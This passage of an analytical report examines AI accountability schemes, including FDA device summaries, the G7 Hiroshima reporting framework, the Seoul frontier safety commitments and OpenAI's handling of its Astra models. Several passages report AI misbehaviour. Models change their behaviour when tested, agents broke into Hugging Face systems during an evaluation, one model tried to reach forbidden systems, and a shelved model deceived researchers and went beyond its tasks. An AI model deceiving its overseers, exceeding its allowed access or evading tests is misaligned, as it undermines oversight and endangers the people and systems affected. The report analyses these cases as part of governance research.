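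Papakonstantinou and colleagues also acknowledge that the most capable AI systems increasingly recognise when they are being tested and change their behaviour. A program that only classifies X-rays is unlikely to do this, but a certificate for a general-purpose model could describe only how the model behaves during tests. They propose monitoring systems in real use. This should produce better evidence than a test before release, but people would already be exposed to any harm, and someone would still have to notice it.

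A good certificate would also have no effect if buyers chose on price. The proposal therefore depends on governments, insurers and large customers requiring the certificate, as large customers did with SOC 2.

### What approval of a medical device shows

Medical devices are a useful comparison because the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews the product itself before a company can sell it. The FDA also publishes a summary of the evidence for each device. *Regulatory Approval Is Not Enough* (Salih, Díaz and colleagues, 2026) examines how much these summaries reveal about trustworthiness by comparing them with the six principles of FUTURE-AI, an international guideline for AI in healthcare.

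The study began with 1,105 summaries of AI devices cleared between 2021 and 2025. A program searched for words such as "fairness" and "robustness", and seven researchers then judged whether evidence backed each mention. They also read summaries in which the program had found nothing. They excluded 586 for containing no relevant evidence and analysed the other 519.

This choice makes the published percentages look better than they would across all the devices. The last column of the table gives the percentages for all 1,105, assuming the excluded summaries had nothing to report.

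| Principle | Example of evidence | Summaries | Share of 519 | Share of 1,105 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness | Tests with noisy or varied data | 299 | 57.6% | 27% |
| Universality | Tests at several institutions | 174 | 33.5% | 16% |
| Usability | Feedback from clinicians | 136 | 26.2% | 12% |
| Fairness | Results for different groups of patients | 130 | 25.0% | 12% |
| Traceability | Records of data and model versions | 43 | 8.3% | 4% |
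| Explainability | Highlighting the area that led to a result | 18 | 3.5% | 2% |

No summary had evidence on all six principles. Of the 1,105 summaries, 586 were excluded, and 128 of the remaining 519 had evidence on none of the principles. Together, these two groups account for 714 summaries, or 65% of the total.

The summaries did not become more complete overall between 2021 and 2025. Among the 519, the share with evidence on fairness rose from 12.8% to 33.5%, but the share with evidence on usability fell from 36.2% to 16.2%.

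A missing entry does not mean that a device is unfair or unreliable. The company may have done the tests and described them only in its confidential submission to the FDA. The FDA does not require companies to follow FUTURE-AI, whose first author, Karim Lekadir, also co-wrote the study. FUTURE-AI appeared in a medical journal in 2025, after the FDA had cleared many of these devices. But the FDA and its British and Canadian counterparts had issued principles on similar subjects in 2021, so the topics were not new to manufacturers.

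Salih and colleagues conclude that approval should not substitute for trustworthiness. Their data support a slightly narrower conclusion, that an outsider usually can't judge a device's trustworthiness from the public summary. For example, a hospital with older X-ray machines needs to know whether a manufacturer has tested its software on them, but could not find this out from most summaries. Salih and colleagues recommend that every summary have a standard section on trustworthiness, including how the manufacturer will monitor the device after it goes on sale. Where a manufacturer has already given the FDA the evidence in confidence, adding this section would mostly mean publishing that evidence.

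## The G7 Hiroshima code of conduct and its company reports

The Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct is a voluntary code for organisations that develop advanced AI systems. The G7, a group of seven large industrial democracies, agreed on it in 2023. Since February 2025, companies have been able to report on how they apply it by answering a questionnaire from the OECD, which publishes the answers on its website. Companies that report don't have to satisfy any outside body that they follow the code.

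### From a summit to a questionnaire

G7 leaders launched the Hiroshima AI Process at their summit in May 2023, when generative AI was spreading quickly. That December, their digital ministers adopted a policy framework that includes two sets of guidance. The guiding principles apply to everyone who designs, develops, deploys or uses advanced AI. The code of conduct gives developers more detailed advice in the form of 11 actions, as Bogen, Kerry and colleagues (2026) explain in *The HAIP Reporting Framework*, a study from the Brookings Institution and the Center for Democracy and Technology.

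Under the code, developers should assess and reduce risks before release, deal with misuse afterwards, publish what their systems can and can't do, share information about incidents, and disclose their policies for managing risk. They should also secure their systems, help users recognise AI-generated content, fund safety research, apply AI to global problems, support technical standards, and protect personal data and intellectual property. *The Gender Code* (2025) points out that neither the code nor the twelve guiding principles mention gender, although the later questionnaire does cover harmful bias.

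In March 2024, the G7 ministers committed to monitoring how organisations apply the code, and the G7 then asked the OECD for a method. Twenty organisations from ten countries tested a draft questionnaire that summer, according to the UK government's *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima artificial intelligence process* (2024). The OECD launched the final version at the Paris AI summit in February 2025.

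Seventeen organisations helped to shape the questions, according to *Preliminary Insights and Recommendations for HAIP Reporting Framework* (Ema, Kudo and Jitsuzumi, 2025). Most were companies that might later have to answer them, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Microsoft. Their involvement probably made the questions more practical, but the companies had little reason to propose questions that would embarrass them.

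### Seven parts and 39 questions

The original questionnaire, the OECD's *Reporting framework for the Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct*, has seven parts, each tied to one or more of the code's actions. The examples below are paraphrases.

| Part | Questions | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying and evaluating risk | 8 | How do you test whether a system is ready to leave development? |
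| Managing risk and information security | 8 | How do you protect privacy? |
| Transparency reporting | 5 | Do you publish your systems' capabilities and limitations? |
| Governance and incident management | 8 | Do you train staff in your risk policies? |
| Content authentication | 2 | Do you label or watermark AI-generated content? |
| Safety research and investment | 4 | What research do you fund to reduce AI's social and environmental risks? |
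| Human and global interests | 4 | Do you support programmes that teach people about AI? |

The total of 39 understates the work, because some entries contain several questions. One entry on information security has five sub-questions, the last about whether the company has a programme for detecting threats from its own staff. Nearly all the answers are free text with no length limit.

No question requires a company to give a test result, the number of incidents or the name of an auditor. For example, a company has to state whether it uses metrics to evaluate risk, but not the results. The last two parts contain eight questions in total about research and work that benefits society, and most companies will have something favorable to report on these topics.

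The OECD publishes each report in full and "does not review, screen, verify, or redact" it first. The company is solely responsible for the report's accuracy and ticks a box to confirm that the answers are truthful to the best of its knowledge. Participants receive recognition under a "HAIP Brand", named after the Hiroshima AI Process. The OECD warns that this recognition does not certify that they comply with the code, and that neither the recognition nor a listing in the OECD's catalogue of tools is an endorsement.

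Publishing the Hiroshima reports provides an informal check that the EU's private checklist lacks. A competitor or journalist can read a report and challenge it, and an employee who knows that an answer is false can dispute a specific public statement.

### Who reported in the first cycle

Bogen and colleagues examined the 24 reports that organisations had submitted by late November 2025. Japanese organisations wrote nine of them and American organisations seven. Canada and Germany accounted for two reports each, and four other countries, including Israel and South Korea, for one each. Eighteen of the organisations had at least 250 employees, and three had fewer than ten. Fayston Preparatory School, the South Korean participant, answered the same questionnaire as OpenAI and Google.

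A school could take part because the OECD defines "advanced AI systems" about as broadly as AI systems in general. The rules on location were stricter, and organisations had to come from countries that belonged to the OECD or the Global Partnership on AI, or that adhered to the OECD Recommendation. Bogen and colleagues found that this excluded organisations from 13 countries whose governments had publicly supported the Hiroshima process, including Indonesia and Nigeria, though companies from three of the 13 may be eligible through their countries' EU membership.

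The reports ranged from 9 to 60 pages. Thirteen described practices across the whole company, ten combined company policies with details of specific models, and one focused on models. Eight organisations wrote mainly as developers, six wrote mainly as deployers, and the rest mixed the two roles or took another approach. TELUS Digital, a Canadian company, marked several sections as not applicable because it did not deploy advanced AI systems.

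These differences make comparison difficult even when each answer is accurate. A company-wide policy of testing for bias, for instance, does not show whether a particular model passed. Bogen and colleagues also found that most organisations did not clearly separate existing practices from planned or trial ones. Many described safety tests, but few gave error rates or other figures that would help outsiders judge whether the tests worked.

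Some of the vagueness comes from the questions. An organisation asked whether it has a privacy policy can answer fully with "yes". But Bogen and colleagues noticed that some leading model developers relied heavily on links to material they had already published, although they had the staff to answer in detail. Smaller organisations, which had less to link to, more often wrote out their answers.

Bogen and colleagues supplemented the reports with interviews and a survey that drew 110 responses. About half the respondents knew of the framework but not in detail. The researchers recruited people through LinkedIn, mailing lists and Slack channels for those interested in AI, so awareness among ordinary business customers is probably lower. Google, Microsoft and Amazon, which all submitted reports, donate to Brookings, and one of the researchers now works for Amazon's cloud business. The study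 still criticises large developers' answers, and anyone can check its main findings against the published reports.

### What the OECD found in 20 reports

The OECD published its own analysis, *How are AI developers managing risks?* (Perset and Fialho Esposito), in September 2025, covering the 20 reports then available. The OECD's *G7 AI transparency reporting* summarises the findings. Larger technology companies tended to concentrate on risks to society and described more advanced ways of evaluating them. Most organisations told users when they were dealing with AI, but few had adopted technical methods such as watermarks. Companies selling to consumers often published documents about their models, while those selling to businesses mainly gave customers this information through contracts.

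Because of the last difference, a short public report can be misleading. A software supplier might tell its customers in detail about a model's weaknesses but publish almost none of this, so a reader who saw only the Hiroshima report would underestimate how much the supplier discloses.

In *A hint of an AI 'Brussels effect'?* (2025), Hersey noted that the companies often mentioned EU legislation as an influence on their approach. If they adopted a practice because of European law, it can't be attributed to the Hiroshima code, even if it matches one of the code's 11 actions.

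The OECD analysis is more useful as a description of what twenty organisations were prepared to say in public than as evidence of a cultural shift. Its summary says that "transparency is becoming a norm, not an exception", but the reports can't show this because they were voluntary, and companies with little to show could choose not to submit one.

### Two answers to one question

Bogen and colleagues expect business customers to use the reports when choosing a supplier. For example, an insurance company might compare OpenAI and Anthropic when choosing a language model to answer its customers' questions. The two developers' first reports both appeared on 15 April 2025. Each developer had to describe how it tests whether a system is ready to move beyond development, such as by red-teaming, in which people attack the system to find its weaknesses.

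OpenAI's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) gives a five-paragraph answer, while Anthropic's 2025 report of the same title gives a one-sentence answer that directs readers to the Transparency Hub on the company's website.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Methods | Red-teaming by people and by automated tools | On the website |
| Outside testers | More than 100 for the model GPT-4o, speaking 45 languages; also the US and UK AI safety institutes and the evaluators METR and Apollo | On the website |
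| What the tests found | In separate documents about each model | On the website and in separate documents |
| Does it use incident reports to identify risks? | Yes | Yes |

The insurer can compare only the last row directly, because that question had a yes-or-no answer. The other rows don't show that OpenAI tests its models more carefully, because Anthropic's website and model documents might describe equally thorough tests. The insurer would have to read them to find out.

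OpenAI's longer answer also leaves out what the insurer most needs to know: what the testers found, what OpenAI fixed, and which result would have stopped the release. An earlier answer does give a general rule that a model with "High" capability in a risk category needs sufficient safeguards before release. The number of testers and languages measures effort, and the tester figures are for GPT-4o, while the insurer would probably be buying a later model.

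Anthropic's links are also a problem because the company updates its Transparency Hub with each model release, as it explains in its report. Someone who follows a link in December 2026 may therefore find a different text from the one Anthropic relied on in April 2025. Bogen and colleagues recommend that companies put the information in the report itself, even if they have to copy it from elsewhere. Readers would then have a dated statement to compare with later ones.

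### What companies gained, and why they oppose scores

Ema and colleagues interviewed people from 11 of the first 19 participants in April and May 2025. Seven were Japanese companies and four were American: Microsoft, Salesforce, OpenAI and Google. Interviews lasted about 30 to 45 minutes per company, mostly with the people who had drafted the reports. The interviewees spoke for themselves rather than officially for their employers, and the researchers kept their answers anonymous. The eight organisations that did not take part included Anthropic and several of the smallest participants, so the study covers the difficulties of small organisations less well.

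The interviewees had written their reports for different readers. Some wanted to show international bodies or regulators that they were responsible, some wrote for business customers, and others wrote for the public, including students looking for jobs. Many also valued the exercise for its effect on their own staff. A report for a customer's engineers will look different from one for students, even if the two companies manage risk in the same way.

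Preparing a report led departments to coordinate and think about who was responsible for what. The OECD's analysis likewise found that it clarified roles and improved communication between technical, legal and executive teams. This is plausible, because an engineer and a lawyer may discover while drafting an answer that each thought the other handled incident reports. But the evidence comes from organisations that chose to take part, and neither study tested whether their AI systems became safer.

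The work involved also varied. The OECD's *How to complete the HAIP Reporting Framework* estimates that the form takes about three to four hours. Some interviewees had mainly reorganised material that was already public, but several Japanese companies found it hard to coordinate the departments involved. The later *HAIP Handbook* (Ema, Kudo and Jitsuzumi, 2025) provides guidance and a worksheet to help organisations prepare.

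Interviewees disagreed about how much freedom the form should allow. Many found questions unclear or did not know how much detail to give, and some suggested a page limit. Others thought the ambiguity was useful because it let companies with very different products take part and left room for new technology such as AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision.

Scoring met stronger opposition. At a meeting in Tokyo in June 2025, Ema and colleagues presented criteria for evaluating reports and a sample ranking, and several participants objected strongly. According to the OECD's summary, the main reasons were that a ranking could penalise honesty and discourage companies from reporting. A company that admitted its tests had missed a serious problem might score lower than one that left the subject out. Ema and colleagues add that companies might start writing their reports to raise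 their scores, and the scores would then reveal less about what the companies do.

These are good arguments against a crude ranking, but the people who made them represented companies that would have been ranked. Bogen and colleagues suggest that companies may resist closer comparison because it would expose their weaknesses. Without comparison, careful companies also gain nothing extra for their care, as Papakonstantinou and colleagues described. The OECD itself presented the *G7 reporting framework* as a way to make companies' measures against risk comparable.

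Readers could compare reports without an overall score. Bogen and colleagues propose that companies state whether an independent auditor has checked any parts of the report and, if so, who did it, when, and what they found. The insurer could then prefer a supplier whose safety tests an outsider had checked, and ignore sections that don't matter to it. Ema and colleagues prefer to leave external audits to separate schemes. This would keep the form manageable for small companies, but readers would have to look for the audits themselves.

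### The 2026 revision

The OECD launched version 2.0 on 28 May 2026, after a pilot with organisations from seven countries. According to the OECD (2026), the new form distinguishes developers of models, developers of applications and deployers so that each can focus on the questions relevant to its role. It is also simpler, partly to help small firms, and covers AI agents. Several questions now combine tick boxes with space for an explanation, which addresses one of the main complaints about the first version. Large companies again had a say in the design, with Microsoft taking part in the task force that developed the new version, according to IT Brief Australia.

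By the end of November 2026, the OECD's public list contained 60 reports, 25 from 2025 and 35 from 2026. Sixteen organisations appear in both years, so the list covers 44 organisations. Ten of the 19 newcomers in 2026 are French, including RATP, which runs much of Paris's public transport. The simpler form may have attracted them, and so may France's G7 presidency and its hosting of the launch.

More than 50 organisations pledged at the launch to complete the new form, but six months later only about 20 of them had a 2026 report on the list. Amazon and the French model developer Mistral AI were among those without one, while Anthropic had reported although it was not on the list of pledges. Meta, which helped to shape the original questions, has not reported in either year. Organisations can still report at any time, but the code provides no penalty if they don't.

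The OECD originally planned to base its next review on reports received by 1 September 2026. Its *Inside AI risk management*, published on 23 November, says that reports submitted by 15 January 2027 will inform the analysis, so the full review has yet to appear. The OECD has published early findings from 31 reports submitted between June and September.

The OECD's *Governing agentic AI*, from 1 December, shows what the new form makes possible:

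| Finding | Organisations |
|---|---|
| Submitted one of the reports analysed | 31 |
| Build or use AI agents | 26 |
| Report specific practices for identifying risks from agents | 20 |
| Describe how they include agents in managing risk throughout a system's life | 16 |
| Describe assessing the tools, data and surroundings of an agent as well as the model | 8 |

The last row matters because an agent with access to a company's email or payments can do damage that a test of the model alone might not reveal. Eighteen of the 26 organisations that build or use agents did not describe an assessment of the agents themselves. Some may have done one without reporting it, and nobody has checked the eight that were reported. The result is still more useful than the first cycle's general descriptions, because a customer can now ask a supplier a precise question.

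The revision may also reduce the work of reporting for companies that sell in Europe. In the OECD's *Bridging frameworks*, CeSIA, a French AI safety organisation, compared the new questions with the EU's AI Act and its code of practice for general-purpose models. It found that 80% of the questions touch on requirements in the EU rules, and that 58% of those, or a little under half of all the questions, align at least partly. A company could therefore reuse some of its legal paperwork but would still have to write many answers from scratch.

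Companies still vouch for their own answers under version 2.0. In *Unmitigated?*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) describe the Hiroshima framework as voluntary, self-attested and unverified. They want each company to state which AI risks it faces and which measures address them, so that outsiders can judge whether it is managing the most important risks.

Their study of public documents from 200 of the world's largest companies suggests that when companies choose which risks to mention, they mention some far more often than others. Among developers of general-purpose AI in the sample, 85% acknowledged the risk of discrimination, but only 15% acknowledged misalignment, meaning that an AI system might pursue goals its developers did not intend. The sample excludes several leading developers because they were not listed on a stock exchange, and a company can manage a risk it does not mention.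 But a customer who relied on such documents would learn much more about discrimination than about misalignment.

### Could voluntary reports lead to something stronger?

The Hiroshima framework could be at an early stage of the same development that climate reporting went through. Saeri and colleagues describe how companies first reported their emissions voluntarily and inconsistently, until a common framework in 2017 made the reports easier to compare and gave regulators a basis for rules. Research they cite found that after the United Kingdom required listed companies to include emissions in their annual reports, those companies cut their emissions by about 8% relative to European peers.

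The British reduction followed a legal requirement, whereas reporting under the Hiroshima code is voluntary. Greenhouse gases also have a common unit, so a reader can see whether a company emitted less than the year before, but AI risk has no such unit. Researchers could carry out a more modest test on the 16 organisations that have now reported twice, by checking whether practices planned in 2025 were reported as working in 2026. This will be difficult because the OECD changed the questions in between and many of the first reports did not distinguish plans from practice.

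## The Seoul commitments of frontier AI companies

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments are voluntary promises that 16 companies made at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024. Four more companies signed later. Each company agreed to publish a safety framework explaining how it will recognise a model capable of severe harm and what it will do about it. Signatories also promised to stop developing or deploying a model under certain conditions, whereas companies that report under the Hiroshima code describe their practices in general.

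### What the companies promised

The full text is in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), an entry in a database of AI policy documents. It contains eight commitments, and the first four make up the core of a framework:

1. Assess the risks of a frontier model before deploying it and, "as appropriate", before and during training.
2. Set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless adequately reduced, and monitor how close each model comes to them.
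3. Explain which safeguards will keep the risks below the thresholds, such as changing the model's behaviour or protecting its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy and run).
4. Decide in advance what to do if a model reaches a threshold. In the extreme case, do not develop or deploy the model at all.

In the other four, the companies promise to keep improving these methods, assign people and money to them, be open about how they apply them, and explain what part outsiders play.

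The promise not to develop a model if its risks cannot be kept below set thresholds is unusually strong for a voluntary text. But each company sets its own thresholds, with advice from its government "as appropriate", and may go ahead if it judges that the remaining risk is below them. It can also withhold sensitive commercial information from the public. The text provides no penalty and names no body to review the companies' safety frameworks.

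The commitments also apply only to models that match or exceed the most advanced ones. A company that has fallen behind could therefore argue that it has no model to assess, although it promised to publish a framework by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025.

### From a danger to a decision

In a typical framework, the company names a danger, sets a capability threshold at which the danger becomes serious, tests its models against that threshold, adds safeguards to any model that reaches it, and then decides whether to proceed.

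OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers harm on the scale of thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI tracks three dangers: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research, including by improving itself. To be tracked, a danger has to be plausible, measurable, severe, beyond what people could do with the tools of about 2021, and either immediate or impossible to remedy.

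Each danger has two thresholds, High and Critical. A model's cyber capability is High if, for example, it can automate a whole attack on a reasonably well-defended target. It is Critical if the model can find unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems and turn them into working attacks without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack from a general goal. OpenAI has to put sufficient safeguards in place before it releases a High model. A Critical model also needs them during development, since it could do damage before its release.

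OpenAI runs automated tests on every model the framework covers, and can follow up with "deep dives" such as attacks by human experts. The testers use a version of the model that almost never refuses, because refusals would hide what it can do. OpenAI still treats the result as a lower bound on the model's capabilities, since users may later find ways to make it do more.

Staff then write one report on the model's capabilities and another on its safeguards. The Safety Advisory Group, a group of OpenAI leaders, reads both and makes a recommendation, which top leadership can reject. A committee of the board oversees these decisions. If OpenAI decides that a release warrants deeper testing, outside evaluators take part "when available and feasible". The process is therefore a self-assessment, though a much more demanding one than the EU's checklist.

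### The first model above the Critical threshold

OpenAI had to apply the Critical rules for the first time in August 2026, to a model called Astra. It described the sequence of events in its own posts, *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), *Path to Astra* (2026) and, at the release, *Safety overview* (2026).

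| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| 7 August | Announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability, and paused internal work on Astra that lacked stricter security |
| 18 August | Reported a two-week pause in some training, kept its largest planned run on hold, and promised to develop the framework further |
| 28 August | Restarted the large training run |
| 1 September | Announced that Astra was Critical and that its safeguards were sufficient for release |
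| 3 September | Released the model as GPT-6 Astra |

The evidence on capability was strong. Astra scored 100% on a test of turning known software flaws into attacks. It might have learned about those flaws in training, so OpenAI built a second test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently. During this test, Astra discovered and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In expert-led trials, it also broke out of a well-protected browser to run commands on the computer, and went from an ordinary user account to full control of an operating system.

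OpenAI's evidence on the safeguards is harder to judge. In a test of attempts to trick models into giving forbidden help, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The framework requires OpenAI to set a target for each safeguard, but the post does not give the one for refusals, so readers can't tell whether 91.5% met it comfortably. As further protection, OpenAI monitors for misuse and initially limited advanced cybersecurity work to a small group of testers.

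It is also unclear whether OpenAI followed the framework's strictest rule, which requires it to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. It halted some work on Astra, continued smaller-scale training under tighter controls, and restarted the large run four days before announcing that the model was Critical. OpenAI could argue that the rule did not apply until it concluded that Astra was Critical, or that its new security requirements were the missing standard. But in 2025 it had expected to update the framework before any model became Critical, and it apparently released Astra without doing so.

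The framework was only one reason for the delay. OpenAI attributes the two-week pause to the Hugging Face incident, the break-in by its AI agents that the UN's scientific panel examined. Astra was not involved. The agents were being tested on their ability to attack computer systems, so the damage occurred during the kind of evaluation that safety frameworks depend on. OpenAI believes the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the break-in. It also acknowledges that it had not been monitoring all training and testing in which models used tools. It has since expanded this monitoring, which uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the activity it covers.

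### Who has published a framework

METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI models, introduced the idea of these frameworks in 2023. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted twelve companies that had published one by December 2025, out of 20 signatories. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published theirs before the Seoul summit, so the commitments could have prompted at most nine of the twelve.

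METR's undated list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, names the others. 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI had published nothing that METR counts as a framework. These six include all three Chinese signatories. IBM had summarised its existing governance practices but had not published a framework for severe risks, and Samsung had published one for AI that runs on its devices. DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, two other leading Chinese developers, did not sign the commitments.

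METR also checked which of nine elements each framework contained:

| Element | Frameworks containing it (of 12) |
|---|---|
| Safeguards for deployed models | 12 |
| Accountability | 12 |
| A process for updating the policy | 12 |
| Security for model weights | 11 |
| Capability thresholds | 9 |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 |
| Timing or frequency of tests | 9 |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 |
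| Tests that bring out a model's full capabilities | 7 |

The companies promised at Seoul to set thresholds and, if necessary, to stop both development and deployment. By METR's count, the frameworks of Cohere, Naver and Nvidia had no capability thresholds. Only those of Anthropic, G42, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI had conditions for halting both development and deployment. Only these six had all nine elements that METR counted. Amazon's framework had eight, Magic's seven, xAI's six, Naver's and Nvidia's five each, and Cohere's four.

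METR recorded only whether an element was present, so a precise threshold counts the same as a vague one in these numbers. A company could also use another kind of threshold, since the Seoul text allows estimates of risk as well as measures of capability. But a framework that never mentions stopping does not fulfil the fourth commitment.

The comparison is also a year old, and companies revise their frameworks often. METR's *Published company policies* shows that Anthropic replaced version 2.2 of its framework, which METR had analysed, with version 3.0 in February 2026 and has since reached version 3.4. *Time* reported that version 3.0 dropped Anthropic's central 2023 promise not to train a model unless it could guarantee in advance that its safety measures were adequate. METR's tally of conditions for halting development may therefore now be too high.

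### Scores for an earlier American pledge

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025 AIES conference on AI ethics) is the most systematic study of whether AI companies keep such promises. It scores all 16 companies that signed a separate set of commitments, which the White House obtained in 2023 and 2024. Ten of these companies also signed the Seoul commitments.

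The researchers divided the eight White House commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company had outsiders attack its models to find weaknesses, or whether it rewarded people who reported flaws in its AI systems. They searched documents the companies had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers independently scored each company on every indicator. They agreed on 363 of the 480 decisions, or 76%, and the whole team settled the rest.

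| Company | Score |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83.3% |
| Anthropic | 80.0% |
| Google | 76.7% |
| Microsoft | 73.3% |
| Amazon, Meta | 66.7% each |
| IBM | 53.3% |
| Nvidia, Salesforce | 50.0% each |
| Cohere | 43.4% |
| Adobe, Inflection, Palantir, Scale AI, Stability AI | 36.7% each |
| Apple | 13.3% |

The average score was a little over 50%. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where 11 of the 16 scored zero. The paper gives two averages for this commitment, 17% and 22.9%. Since 11 companies have zero and none has full marks on the three indicators, the average can't exceed 21%, so only the 17% figure fits the reported scores.

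A low score means that a company published too little evidence, not necessarily that it broke a promise. Only one of the eight commitments required public reporting, and a company may have good reasons for not disclosing how it protects its model weights. Some high scores are undeserved. Fourteen companies scored 100% on labelling AI-generated audio and images, in many cases because they made no models that produce either. Meta received a point for protecting children through its work with two charities, although Wang and colleagues note that encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child abuse material.

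The study did not test whether the pledge changed anything. The six companies in the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, averaged 74%, against 41% for the other ten. The first companies to sign also scored higher than those that signed later. Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signatories already worked in ways that matched the commitments.

The scores don't apply to the Seoul pledges, because the White House commitments contain no thresholds and no promise to stop. But they do suggest how to write better pledges. Wang and colleagues recommend specifying what evidence would show that a company had kept each promise, and fitting promises to each company's role, since some signatories hardly develop models. They also want companies to report on what they have done after a set period, such as six months. The Seoul companies promised to publish a document by a fixed date, which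 made it much easier to identify those that had not done so.

### Do frameworks change decisions?

In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra on safety grounds, saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Ray, 2026). According to the *Wall Street Journal*, as summarised by Gangwar (2026), the model had not followed instructions in internal tests, had tried to deceive researchers and had gone beyond its assigned tasks.

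This is good evidence that internal tests can stop a release. It is weaker evidence for the framework, because deception is not one of the three dangers OpenAI tracks. Deception is still relevant to the framework, because a model with Critical cyber capability needs safeguards against its own misbehaviour, and finding few signs of deception is one way for OpenAI to show that these are sufficient. But OpenAI also had commercial reasons to shelve the model. A model that ignores instructions is a poor product, and shelving it cost OpenAI less because it had released GPT-6 Astra only weeks earlier and still had that to sell.

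The failure also shows that a good result for one version guarantees little about the next. In a test based on the Hugging Face incident, GPT-5.6 Sol without its usual safeguards tried to break into forbidden systems in 56% of runs, while the original Astra never did. OpenAI called Astra its most aligned model to date, but four weeks later it shelved the model's successor over alignment problems.

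Companies can also change their rules. In its 2025 revision, OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion, such as the use of AI to manipulate voters, because it did not fit the new definition of severe harm. The revision also allows OpenAI to lower its safeguards if a rival releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would have to announce the change, judge that the change did not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and remain more careful than the rival. These conditions limit how far OpenAI can lower its safeguards, but its standard still depends partly on its least careful competitor.

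The Seoul text permits a company to change its framework as long as it publicly explains its reasons. A framework that could never change would soon be useless, because the dangers of AI and the tests for them keep changing. But a company is most likely to want a looser rule when the existing one would delay a valuable product.

More outside scrutiny may help. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce would independently evaluate the company's safeguards, its monitoring and the alignment of its models. The arrangements include a secure workplace on OpenAI's premises, a procedure for disputes, and disclosure of conflicts of interest. This is closer to verification than anything the Seoul text requires, but it is voluntary and at a pilot stage. METR will also now be assessing a company whose framework it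 compares with those of others.

### From promise to state law

Later AI summits did little to enforce the pledges. On 7 February 2025, shortly before the Paris summit, the British government added further signatories to its official page, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). The Paris summit's closing statement noted the earlier voluntary commitments but set up no way to check them. At the New Delhi summit in February 2026, companies made new voluntary commitments on other subjects, including sharing data on how people use AI and testing models in more languages.

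American states have turned the promise to publish into a legal duty for the largest developers. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) describes the laws in California and New York and mentions a similar one in Illinois. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) explains the audits in Illinois, the first state to require them of these developers.

| Law | In effect from | Main duties |
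|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish a framework, report serious safety incidents within 15 days, protect whistleblowers |
| New York, RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | Publish a framework, report serious safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Start of 2027 | Similar to the other two, plus an annual independent audit from 2028 |

The New York law covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and sets a fine of up to $1 million for a first violation. That is less than 0.2% of such a developer's annual revenue, so the embarrassment may matter more than the fine.

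California's law requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework, according to the statute as quoted by METR. A developer that breaks its own framework can therefore break the law. The framework must explain how the developer defines thresholds for catastrophic risk and checks whether a model has reached them, but the developer still chooses the thresholds. A cautious company therefore has a reason to promise less, since a competitor with a vaguer framework has fewer ways to violate it.

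In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a separate *Frontier Governance Framework* to show how its practices align with California's law and the EU's code for general-purpose models. It kept the Preparedness Framework for its own approach, including practices that go beyond the law. The *Frontier Governance Framework* notes that the two documents may define catastrophic risk differently. Separating them is a sensible way to deal with legal definitions, but a promise that appears only in the voluntary document may be harder to enforce.

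*OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports a September 2026 allegation by the Midas Project, a watchdog group. The group alleged that OpenAI had not published risk assessments it had committed to, including one on loss of control, and might have broken California's law with its latest releases. The allegation comes from a campaign group and is not a ruling. Under the Seoul commitments alone, no authority could have acted on a missing assessment, which would have been at most a broken promise.

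The audits in Illinois could provide the independent check that the Seoul text lacks. But if auditors check only whether a developer followed its own framework, a developer with lenient thresholds could pass every year. ISO/IEC 42001 audits have the same weakness.

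## The Council of Europe's AI treaty

The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence is a treaty about the effects of AI on human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the European Union, opened it for signature on 5 September 2024. The Council of Europe (2026) describes it as the first legally binding international treaty of its kind, but it is not yet in force because too few signatories have ratified it.

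The Council of Europe's AI treaty would bind governments, whereas the American state laws on frontier AI impose duties directly on developers. Governments would have to make sure that the AI systems used in their countries respect human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The treaty is a framework convention, which means that it sets general rules and its parties (those it legally binds) can add more specific agreements later.

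### What governments would have to do

The treaty text, published by the Council of Europe (2024), has seven principles. The wording of the duties attached to them varies in strength.

| Principle | What each party must do |
|---|---|
| Human dignity and individual autonomy | Take measures to respect both |
| Transparency and oversight | Ensure adequate requirements, including for identifying AI-generated content |
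| Accountability and responsibility | Ensure both when AI harms human rights, democracy or the rule of law |
| Equality and non-discrimination | Take measures with a view to ensuring equality, and aim to overcome inequalities |
| Privacy and data protection | Ensure that people's privacy and personal data are safe |
| Reliability | Promote it "as appropriate", for example through quality and security requirements |
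| Safe innovation | Enable supervised testing "as appropriate" |

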